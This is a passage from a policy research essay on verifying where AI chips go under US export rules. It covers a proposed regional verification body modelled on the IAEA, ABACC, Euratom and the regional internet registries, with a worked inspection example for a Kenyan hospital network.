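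A regional verifier could not have done the laboratory work. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the laboratory had to be headquartered in the United States and do the tests there. American officials were willing to trust a private third party, but only one under American jurisdiction. That is a discouraging precedent for a verifier run by ASEAN or the African Union, though such a body would be doing a different job, in places where an American laboratory has no staff.

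Singapore is a newer and more encouraging example. After the November rule appeared, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country was prepared to facilitate American checks on how companies deployed advanced chips, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). Wong also pointed out that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries. Sales records alone can therefore make Singapore look like a much larger user of chips than it is, and location checks could help separate the chips that stay from those that only pass through, on paper or in a warehouse.

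On 17 November, the day before that report, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce. The two governments agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued "trusted access", according to CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026). Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation in a briefing covered by AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Washington regarded the country as a benchmark for trusted AI data centres.

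Singapore was still on the list when Helberg spoke. The praise suggests that American officials value cooperation of this kind, but an agreement to work out arrangements doesn't itself provide any chips. If the arrangements give Singaporean operators faster licences or an exemption, they will be the best evidence yet for the second premise. Even then, Singapore is a rich country with a capable customs service and close ties to Washington, so Indonesia might offer the same checks and get less in return.

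The checks Wong offered to facilitate are also American. They could bring Singapore more chips without giving it any of the control over verification that Gomes wants for developing countries.

### Shipments since the rule

Some buyers may currently be unable to get chips, whatever they can prove. In *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*, Tanner relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told the companies that build servers around its chips, including Dell and Supermicro, to halt deliveries to the four listed Southeast Asian countries. The report, published a week after the rule took effect, cited three people familiar with the matter. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and none of the companies had responded to requests for comment.

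If the report is accurate, the halt went further than the rule, which allows shipments under licence and does not apply to American-owned buyers. Nvidia may have needed time to work out which orders were legal. When a new export control appears, sellers often stop doubtful sales before they study the details, because a wrong shipment can cost them far more than a late one. Better evidence about a buyer could shorten such a pause, but only if the seller trusts the evidence and knows that BIS will accept it.

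The reported halt did not include Brazil, although the same licence requirement applies there. This could be because of the smuggling investigations in Southeast Asia or because fewer orders come from Brazil.

On the day the rule took effect, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call in Malaysia for clearer guidance and more support for companies that now needed licences. By 6 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had asked two ministers to assess the impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). Anwar called the situation worrying but under control, and said the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers.

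That number is a warning about possible job losses, not a count of actual ones. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) suggests that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. That claim calls for the same caution, because American companies are driving much of the new construction in Malaysia and their chips don't need the new licence. Local operators and those with many Chinese tenants have much more to lose.

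Anwar was also negotiating with Washington and trying to bring ASEAN's members to a common position, and had discussed a joint approach with Wong. These efforts are the closest so far to the regional cooperation Gomes has in mind, although the governments are bargaining over trade restrictions and have not announced a joint inspection body. A common position could give them more influence, since four of the five listed countries belong to ASEAN, but it could be hard to maintain if Singapore gets a good arrangement of its own first.

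Singapore's government said that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, in a statement quoted in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Teo asked for trusted access for legitimate businesses. Such access requires some way of telling which businesses are legitimate.

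### Tracing owners and customers

Investigators often have to find out who owns a company, which is harder than finding a chip. A chip can attest to its identity, but there is no equivalent way to verify a company's ultimate parent, so investigators have to follow shareholdings from one company register to the next, and some registers are secret or out of date. Owners can also use relatives or employees as nominal shareholders, or move a company's headquarters to a friendlier country while the same people keep running it.

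Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur orders 2,000 H100s. The company belongs to a Singapore holding company, which belongs to an investment fund in a third country. If the fund's real owner is a Chinese AI developer, the order needed a licence even before November. If the owner is Malaysian, the order needs one now because of the destination. If the owner is American, it needs none. The rules for the same chips can therefore depend on an ownership document that the data centre's manager has not seen and a landmark server does not check.

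The data-centre control also requires operators to examine their customers. BIS expects "robust due diligence" that includes checking for direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the countries of concern. A customer may itself be a reseller that rents the machines to somebody else. An operator can't safely avoid asking, since US export rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as a form of knowledge.

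The Megaspeed investigation shows that a single case can involve several countries, since the company records may be in one, the machines in another and the evidence about the final user in a third. Stan describes Megaspeed as a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. It had a large data centre under construction in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia. Singapore and the United States agreed to keep lines of communication open about investigations involving Megaspeed and Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

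Malaysia has already asked Washington who is importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia. A government that doesn't know who the importers are can't reliably identify their owners either. Sharing company records could help neighbouring countries with this problem, and it wouldn't require new chip technology. But it would require cooperation from countries that profit from keeping ownership secret, and from the exporter, who often has the best list of buyers.

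### American packages and Chinese chips

The US government also promotes exports of the AI technology it restricts. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, AI models, security and applications, and the government can support the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. The packages must still comply with export controls.

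For a health ministry with little technical staff, a complete system with a loan attached may be far more useful than permission to buy chips alone. It would also tie the ministry to American suppliers for everything from the processor to the software that nurses use. A country can get access this way by being a good customer, and verification is one of many conditions. When BIS announced the November rule, it repeated that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The US government therefore has a commercial reason to approve sales as well as a security reason to refuse them. A country that looks likely to buy Chinese systems instead may get better terms.

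That threat is fairly weak for large orders. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese companies that can't freely buy American chips want most of it. Huawei might still supply a few hundred chips for a government project, especially one that China wanted to support. A sale that size would hardly affect Chinese developers, but it could meet all of a small ministry's needs.

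A country that buys Chinese chips can still be subject to US rules. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate those rules, because Huawei had probably made the chips with controlled American technology. Malaysia's quick retreat from Huawei servers the same month suggests that such pressure can work without a formal penalty.

It would not be easy for Malaysian or Brazilian companies to design their own chips and have them made in Taiwan, either. In the November rule, BIS gave chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted data-centre chip if its designer is in a country that needs a licence. A start-up designing a chip for phones or cars could therefore face extra checks, even if it had no interest in training AI models.

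China is preparing export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

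A health ministry could download an open Chinese model and run it on machines it already owns. If it wanted a Chinese company to build a large cluster and install a restricted model there, it might need permission from Beijing, and Washington could also object to the chips used in the cluster.

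## What a regional verification body would do

A regional verification body would collect evidence that an operator in Johor or São Paulo could show to an exporter. Gomes's proposal for such bodies is brief and untested, so most of the practical details here are inferred from the export rules and from methods that researchers designed for US officials.

### Six tasks

To establish where chips are, who owns them and whom they serve, a regional body would probably need to do six things:

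- keep a register of chips, with the serial number, owner and address of each;
- check attestations from chips that can produce them;
- run landmark servers;
- send inspectors to data centres;
- settle disputes, for instance when an operator blames a failed location check on a bad connection;
- report its findings to its members and to exporters.

The register is the easiest part to start. Scher and Thiergart thought a regulator could set one up in less than a year and have owners update it at every sale. Malaysia had to ask Washington who was importing Nvidia chips, which it could have looked up in such a register.

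If a Kenyan hospital network buys chips to run a model that advises nurses, the regional body would establish only whether the chips are in the network's data centre and who is using them. BIS decides whether the sale needs a licence and whether to grant it. Nvidia's attestation service checks that each GPU is genuine and issues a signed token with the result. A national AI regulator decides whether hospitals may use the model on patients, and an AI safety institute tests the model for dangerous abilities. A favourable report from the regional body would not oblige BIS to approve anything.

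### Two thousand chips for a hospital network

Suppose the Kenyan network orders 2,000 H100s for one data centre near Nairobi, and the African Union has already set up a verification body. The table follows the chips from order to disposal.

| Step | Who acts | Record | What the body can establish without Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Hospital network, server seller, BIS if the sale requires a licence | Owner, address and intended use | Who controls the buyer |
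| Shipment | Seller, carrier, Kenyan customs | Serial numbers, air waybill, customs entry | Whether the documents agree |
| Installation | Hospital technicians, inspectors | Rack map, photographs, each chip's public key | How many working machines are in the racks |
| Operation | Hospital, landmark servers, inspectors | Timed replies, visit reports, list of outside users | Roughly where each known chip is, and who rents it |
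| Repair | Hospital, repair company | Serial numbers of old and new chips | Whether the number of failures is plausible |
| Resale or disposal | Hospital, new owner or recycler | Transfer or destruction certificate | Who took the chip, or that a machine destroyed it |

At the order step, the body would identify the buyer's ultimate parent, which is easy for a public hospital network.

Landmarks cannot time the chips until the hospital plugs them in, so the body would have to rely on documents until then. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that smugglers can forge these documents, and that tracing chips through foreign resellers may be impractical unless governments cooperate. A regional body could have an advantage over BIS here because its members control the customs and company records. But it would need the seller's full list of serial numbers, because otherwise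 it could register only the chips that somebody chose to show it.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips from the register instead of reading every serial number. If 100 of the 2,000 chips were missing, a sample of 58 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 280 for the same chance.

Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers filled a site with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. So inspectors need to check the identity of whoever is showing them round and switch on some of the machines.

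They could then collect attestations from the running chips, but this would bring Nvidia back into the process. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* says that even the checking program customers run themselves gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia's cloud. An African body running the program in Addis Ababa would still depend on a company in California for the values it needs to check the attestations.

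The body could depend less on Nvidia after the first visit. If it stores each chip's public key, it can later confirm, without asking Nvidia, that the same chip is replying. It would still have to trust that nobody, including Nvidia, had kept a copy of the chip's secret key. A firmware update might also change the key that signs the replies, and the body would then need new certificates from Nvidia.

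The body also could not tell whether the firmware contains a hidden function. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says several countries would have to audit the hardware and software together to build confidence that there were no backdoors. The board was writing about rival powers, but a health ministry might want the same assurance.

### Checks during use, repair and disposal

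Once the chips are running, a landmark in Nairobi could time their replies every hour, but inspectors would visit much less often. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. At that average rate, a site with 2,000 chips would get a visit about every seven months. If the network spread those chips evenly over 20 hospitals, each hospital would get a visit about every 12 years. A single data centre is much easier to verify, even if the doctors would prefer machines nearby.

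Between visits, the body could ask owners to hand in a few randomly chosen chips for inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that owners deliver them within 24 to 48 hours to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office, which would check and return them. A regional body could use its own office in Nairobi instead. Staff could also direct a live video tour of the data centre and ask a technician to hold up a code, although AI-generated video makes this less reliable than a visit.

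The hospital might rent out idle chips at night. Under BIS's data-centre control, companies with Chinese parents could use at most 758 of the 2,000 H100s without a licence. Morrison Foerster explain that the control also covers later changes in use, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. The body would therefore need to see the rental records as well as the machines.

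*Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts a 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models on American chips there. The chips never left Malaysia, so a location check would have found nothing wrong.

Some chips will leave the hospital for legitimate reasons, such as failure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, 2,000 chips would need about nine replacements a year. If the hospital reported 40, inspectors should ask to see the broken chips, though heat, dust and power cuts could make failures more common there than at the American centre.

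When the hospital sells its chips, the register would need to list the new owner and address. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could watch a recycler shred the hospital's old chips, then mark the chips' keys as dead. Any later reply signed with one of those keys would show that somebody had deceived the inspectors.

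### Gomes's scheme for attestation, scrutiny and response

Gomes also sketches a more ambitious verification scheme for a global body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The idea that regional bodies could run it is an inference. Chips would attest to details of a model's training and safety tests, and to any limits the developer had declared on where and how people may use the model. They would log this information automatically, and officials would conduct further reviews on a fixed schedule.

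Four conditions would lead to closer scrutiny: computing patterns that do not fit the declared work, credible outside reports of a violation, a missed attestation report, or a training run above an agreed threshold. The hospital network could easily meet two of these conditions by accident. It might declare that its chips answer nurses' questions and then spend a month adapting a model to Swahili, which would produce a different pattern. A long internet outage could also make it miss an attestation report.

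The threshold's effect depends on where it is set, which Gomes does not specify. If each H100 sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the whole cluster would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁵ operations but only 35 hours to reach 10²³. A threshold of 10²³ would trigger inspections of fairly ordinary research.

An operator that broke the rules would first have to fix the problem and accept closer monitoring. If it did not, it would lose its certification and some of its ability to work with other governed systems. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international enforcement body, and states could then impose export controls or cut off access to shared pools of governed chips. Gomes acknowledges that the verifying body could not impose export controls itself and would depend on states to act together.

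These steps make sense for a company that hides a large training run. They are harder to apply to a hospital, because Gomes does not explain what would happen to the clinics if their data centre lost its certification. A regional body could give essential services more time to fix a fault. Who should have the authority to slow or stop the chips is a separate question of sovereignty.

Experts also disagree about whether hardware could support a scheme like this between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A body that began with a register, site visits and timed replies could start work before experts agree.

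### Sharing the work among small states

A country with 40 AI chips has little use for its own attestation laboratory. It could share one through Gomes's compliance consortia, but Gomes does not explain how the members would divide the work. A shared team could maintain the register's software, run the landmarks and train inspectors, while each state supplied a few officials to arrange site access and search local company records.

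Gomes lists the consortia separately from the regional authorities. Keeping them apart makes sense because consortium staff might help the hospital set up its attestation software, and if they later inspected the hospital, they would be judging their own work.

### The African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur as hosts

Gomes names three possible hosts but does not compare them. None has a general power to send inspectors into private data centres.

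| Host | How members decide | Differences in readiness |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | By consensus, or by a two-thirds majority if that fails | South Africa has cloud regions with AI chips, while most members have no public cloud region at all |
| ASEAN | By consultation and consensus | Singapore ranks 2nd in the world for government AI readiness, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd |
| Mercosur | By consensus, with every member present | Brazil has cloud regions with AI chips, and the latest census found none elsewhere in South America |

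The African Union's voting rule looks the most helpful, because one reluctant government cannot block a decision. But a treaty that created inspection powers would bind only the states that ratified it, and a government that had voted against inspections could still make them difficult. The Union would also have to serve 55 members, many of which have almost nothing to inspect.

ASEAN has the most immediate use for a verification body, since four of the five countries on BIS's new list are members, but it also has a strong tradition of non-interference. CSIS notes that ASEAN's guide to AI governance is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, and that its members are only starting to consider common rules for data centres. ASEAN's charter allows some members to carry out economic commitments before the others if all members agree. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia might therefore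 be able to start without waiting for Myanmar.

A Mercosur body would spend most of its time in Brazil. Inspectors from Uruguay or Paraguay could find it awkward to accuse operators in the bloc's largest economy. Mercosur decisions also often take effect only after every member has written them into national law. However, Brazil and Argentina have experience inspecting each other's nuclear sites through an agency outside Mercosur.

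A purchase contract could give inspectors access sooner than a treaty could. The hospital network could agree to admit them as a condition of buying the chips, and Kenya could promise them visas. But the body would have no right to enter sites whose owners hadn't signed such a contract, and smugglers would prefer to keep their chips at those sites. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where inspections that focused on declared sites failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme.

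### Inspectors whose governments profit from data centres

Member states have a reason to prefer lenient checks. Data centres bring investment and construction work, and a finding that chips are missing could lead BIS to restrict chip exports to the whole country. A government that controls the body's budget or appoints its inspectors could pressure the inspectors to report no missing chips.

The best evidence on how to limit this kind of bias comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Some auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost.

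The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and randomly assigned half to a new auditing system. These factories could no longer choose their auditors. Instead, the system assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians returned unannounced to check a fifth of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate work. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers tested these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one helped.

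A regional body could copy nearly all of this. It could pay inspectors from a common fund, send them to randomly chosen countries other than their own, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the visits. An inspector who falsified five reports would then have a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked. But the Gujarat auditors were trying to please factory owners, and an inspector under pressure from a government might care less about a bonus for accuracy.

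The random assignment of inspectors also needs protection from tampering. *Corruption in Customs* studied Madagascar's main port, where the rules required officials to assign import declarations to inspectors at random, and found that somebody had manipulated some of the assignments. The declarations involved carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. Madagascar belongs to the African Union, so an African Union verification body should probably draw inspectors' names outside the country under inspection, with other members watching.

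Using inspectors from other member states is a form of peer certification, Harack and colleagues' term for states sending experts to check one another's compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already evaluates countries this way. The weakness is that a Thai inspector who reports a problem in Johor may expect a Malaysian inspector to be equally strict in Bangkok, so both governments might prefer to quietly overlook each other's problems.

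Exporters could guard against this by rechecking a small random sample of sites. Members also have some reason to be strict with one another, because one lenient country could make BIS doubt every report the body issued. Singapore, which is trying to win trusted access, would have a lot to lose from a careless neighbour.

### Why an exporter might accept the findings

BIS has far too few people to check most chips itself. Grunewald reports that one export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit that found officials did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up. Even an imperfect regional body could therefore tell BIS more than it knows now.

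BIS would want more than a certificate of compliance, and would probably ask for serial numbers, the original timing records, prompt notice of missing chips and the right to revisit a site. Harack and colleagues point out that a state checking on others is likely to prefer direct verification because the information is more reliable. The state under inspection is likely to prefer an intermediary, which can help keep its secrets. A regional body would have to give exporters enough evidence to be useful without disclosing everything its inspectors saw.

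A regional body would also compete with private auditors. Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit companies to inspect chips abroad, and that importers hire them to qualify for a licence or a licence exemption. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could punish auditors that didn't follow it, which it could not easily do to the African Union. But importers would choose and pay their own auditors, much as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. BIS's power to withdraw accreditation might reduce this conflict of interest, but wouldn't remove it.

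A regional body could seek accreditation under such a programme and compete with the private auditors. Grunewald lists only companies as candidates, so BIS would have to agree to accept a body belonging to foreign governments as an auditor. BIS might be more willing after a trial in which American officials and regional inspectors visited the same sites separately and compared their results.

### Why members might prefer a regional body

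Direct American checks would be simpler for an exporter, but they would give the hospital network few ways to contest a mistake. If a slow connection made its chips appear to have moved, American officials would decide whether to believe its explanation. A regional body could send somebody to inspect the chips, keep its own record of the visit and argue the case with BIS. It could also spare the hospital network from having to deliver parts of its computer system to a foreign embassy.

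Members would have to give up some privacy to get these benefits. Kenya would have to let inspectors from other African countries see what its hospitals and ministries own, and some governments may trust an American official more than one from a neighboring rival.

A global body would probably demand more than a regional one if it followed the plans researchers have published so far. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require continuous on-site verification of how declared computing clusters use their chips. If the global body could not be sure that chips were not doing prohibited work, their owners would have to turn them off, and inspectors or approved equipment would confirm that they stayed off. The agreement is meant to prevent extremely dangerous AI training, which justifies stricter rules than a hospital in Nairobi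 would need.

However, a global body could send inspectors from countries with no stake in the region's data centres, and the United States would have a seat on it. Both would make its findings easier for BIS to accept. A small African state's choice may depend on whether it would have more influence among 55 African governments or among nearly 200 worldwide, several of which make or control the chips.

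## What existing regional inspection and registry bodies show

No regional body verifies AI chips yet, so the best test of the third premise comes from institutions that track other things. The most useful are those that track uranium and internet addresses, because Gomes bases the verification scheme on nuclear inspections and the compliance consortia on internet address registries.

### How the IAEA keeps track of nuclear material

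The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats nuclear material much as an auditor treats money. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, then reports what comes in and what goes out. Inspectors compare these books with the material itself. For each site and period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 1,020 kg left. If inspectors measure only 1,017 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, it may be stuck inside the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. If the measurements are only accurate to within 5 kg, a 3 kg gap doesn't prove that any uranium is missing.

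The IAEA also judges how much nuclear material is worrying by the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

Gomes explains that the IAEA schedules routine inspections according to the type of facility, how much material it holds and how much passes through it. The IAEA doesn't need to suspect anyone first. Between visits, it relies on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors don't have to remeasure everything inside. If routine inspections don't provide enough information, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection. Some states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

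When the IAEA finds a violation, its Board of Governors can report the state to the UN Security Council. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea because its samples did not match the country's declaration. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it. The Security Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty, and the country tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job well, but they could not make anyone act on their findings. A regional chip body would have the same limitation.

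### Why Brazil and Argentina opened their plants to each other

The closest precedent for regional chip verification is the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It is the world's only bilateral agency of its kind, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*.

In the early 1980s, Brazil and Argentina both had military governments and were learning to enrich uranium at plants the IAEA did not inspect. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, if enriched further, a bomb. Neither country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Each could therefore suspect the other of seeking a bomb, and foreign suppliers could suspect both.

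After civilian governments took over in Argentina and Brazil, Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, showed Brazil's president, José Sarney, the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987. Sarney hosted Alfonsín at a Brazilian nuclear site the next year. The two countries approved a common accounting system in November 1990, and Nuclear Engineering International dates the start of reciprocal inspections to that agreement. They created ABACC by treaty in July 1991, and it carried out its first inspections in 1992.

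Both governments benefited because they could reassure each other and the rest of the world while keeping their nuclear programmes. They did this through an institution of their own before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. It probably also helped that the two were, in Physics Today's phrase, "rivals rather than mortal enemies", because a country that expects an invasion is unlikely to let its neighbour's engineers into its most sensitive plants.

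The treaty that founded ABACC came six years after Brazil returned to civilian rule. The presidents spent several of those years on visits and non-binding declarations. The African Union or ASEAN might need a similar preparatory period, perhaps exchanging chip registers before anybody inspects a data centre.

### How ABACC inspects

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. A commission with two members from each country governs the agency, and the posts of secretary and deputy secretary swap between the two nationalities every year. Each government nominates inspectors, who mostly work in its nuclear industry and join ABACC only for particular missions. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) presents this as an advantage, because an engineer who runs a fuel plant knows where to look in someone else's. The drawback is that the inspectors'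 regular employers belong to the same industry as the plants they visit.

The same report gives a good idea of what the work involves:

| Activity in 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks of the physical stock | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check that a plant matches its declared design | 39 | 22 |
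| Inspector-days spent on inspections | 156 | 387 |

ABACC also applied 1,265 seals that year and made 1,581 measurements with portable equipment. Brazil took up much more inspection time than Argentina, though it had half as many facilities. This was partly because inspectors had to be at the Angra 2 power station almost continuously from April to September while its operators moved spent fuel into dry storage.

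ABACC carried out 112 inspections across 75 facilities, an average of about one and a half per facility. The rate varies widely, since a small laboratory needs far less attention than an enrichment plant. Still, the average is close to the rate Grunewald's estimate implies for a data centre with 2,000 chips, about one visit every seven months. Chip verification would therefore not need unusually frequent inspections by nuclear standards.

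ABACC concluded in 2024, as usual, that Brazil and Argentina had kept their commitments. It has never publicly accused either country of diverting material. That could mean that both have complied, or that neither country's inspectors want to damage the partnership by causing a scandal. An outsider has to check which explanation is right, because ABACC's record alone isn't enough to tell.

### How the IAEA reaches its own conclusions

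A second treaty, the Quadripartite Agreement, provides the outside check. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed it in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. Under the agreement, the IAEA relies on ABACC's accounting system where it can but must verify the findings independently.

ABACC and the IAEA inspect many sites together and share equipment. Of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil in 2024, ABACC owned 47. Both agencies use the same pictures and can read the same seals, but each draws its own conclusion. Working together saves them from measuring everything twice, and an IAEA inspector might notice a problem in Argentina that a Brazilian colleague ignored.

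Because Argentina and Brazil have not accepted the Additional Protocol, the IAEA concludes only that the nuclear material they declared has stayed in peaceful use, not that they have no undeclared material. Similarly, a chip body that inspected only registered data centres could vouch only for the registered chips.

Foreign exporters have given ABACC some formal recognition. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its members' export rules, agreed to accept a regional accounting arrangement as a temporary substitute for the Additional Protocol when members consider selling enrichment technology. This is probably the most encouraging fact about ABACC for the third premise. But the suppliers accepted a system that the IAEA also inspects, so their decision doesn't show that they would have trusted ABACC alone.

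A regional agency can also contribute expertise. ABACC developed a way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, by trapping it on alumina pellets. Laboratories in Europe and at the IAEA helped validate the method, and inspectors first used it on a routine visit in 2024, more than 15 years after ABACC first published it.

### The centrifuges at Resende

The most serious dispute came in 2004, when Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende. Brazil put panels around the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and would not let IAEA inspectors see them in full. It argued that its navy had developed a superior design and that inspectors might reveal it. The IAEA needed to be sure that nobody could remove enriched uranium through hidden pipes.

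Brazil and the IAEA settled their dispute over inspections at the Resende enrichment plant in late 2004. Inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around the centrifuges and measure what entered and left, but the centrifuges themselves stayed largely covered. The plant began operating in 2006. Relations between Brazil and the inspectors now appear normal. In December 2025, six inspectors from ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, and six from the IAEA trained together on inspection procedures, partly at Resende (ABACC 2025).

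ABACC did not prevent this argument, because the IAEA wanted to see more than Brazil would show. The same could easily happen with a chip body. Singapore might let Malaysian inspectors count the machines in a data centre, and BIS might then ask for customer records that the operator considers a trade secret. The compromise is a useful model because inspectors don't have to see what a machine is doing if they can check everything going in and out. At a data centre, they could count the chips and trace the network cables without reading any customer's data.

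### Euratom and the African Commission on Nuclear Energy

ABACC's governments kept nearly all their authority, while the members of Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, gave up much more. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, and the founding treaty gives them access at all times to places, records and people connected with civil nuclear material. If an operator refuses, the Commission can get a court order. It can also punish a company without waiting for the company's government. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months after the company sent enriched uranium to the United States in containers it believed were empty.

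The United States supplied nuclear material under a 1958 agreement with Euratom and at first relied on Euratom's own safeguards. Other countries worried that a group of European states would be inspecting itself, so since the 1970s the IAEA has also verified Euratom's findings. This arrangement later served as a model for ABACC's agreement with the IAEA.

A regional chip body with Euratom's powers could fine a data-centre company in Johor even if the Malaysian government objected. That might eventually substitute for BIS's power over American parent companies. But the Euratom states were also building a common market with its own court, and none of Gomes's three host organisations has an executive with comparable power over private companies.

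The African Commission on Nuclear Energy is closer to what an African chip body might look like at first. The Treaty of Pelindaba, which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone and took effect in 2009, created the Commission to collect reports from members and handle complaints that a country is breaking the treaty. But the Commission has no large inspectorate. If it takes a complaint seriously, it can ask the IAEA to inspect and can send its own representatives along.

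Members have often failed to pay their contributions, and the Commission has had little money or staff. This has done limited damage to verification because the IAEA carries out the inspections. If African states founded a chip body and funded it equally badly, there would be no equivalent of the IAEA to inspect chips in its place.

### How internet registries work

Five regional internet registries, each covering a large part of the world, manage the numerical addresses that devices need to communicate over the internet. They prevent two networks from using the same public address, which would cause confusion. The registries receive blocks of addresses from a central coordinator and allocate them, for a fee, to internet providers and other organisations that run networks. They also keep public databases of who holds which addresses.

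Regional internet registries operate without police powers or a treaty. A registry's authority comes from contracts with its members and from network operators' willingness to rely on its database. Anyone can join the meetings where participants draft its policies and try to reach consensus. Small networks get technical services that none of them could afford to run alone.

Four of the five registries, including those for Latin America and for Asia and the Pacific, have worked without anything like the African registry's collapse. That collapse alone therefore doesn't show that developing regions can't run such institutions.

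### How AFRINIC came apart

AFRINIC is the registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean. *AfriNIC* (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), a student research project based on documents and expert interviews, traces the registry to a 1998 meeting in Cotonou, Benin, where African internet professionals wanted to stop relying on registries elsewhere. Gomes makes much the same case for regional chip verification. AFRINIC gained international recognition in 2005, but legally it was an ordinary company registered in Mauritius, with no immunity from lawsuits.

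The trouble was over scarce IPv4 addresses. Most of the internet still uses this older type of address, which allows only about 4.3 billion. Other registries ran out while AFRINIC had plenty left, so its addresses became valuable. Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles and controlled by the Chinese businessman Lu Heng, obtained millions of them and leased them to firms in China. An academic told Barhoumi and colleagues that people inside AFRINIC had been improperly allocating addresses for profit before Cloud Innovation became involved.

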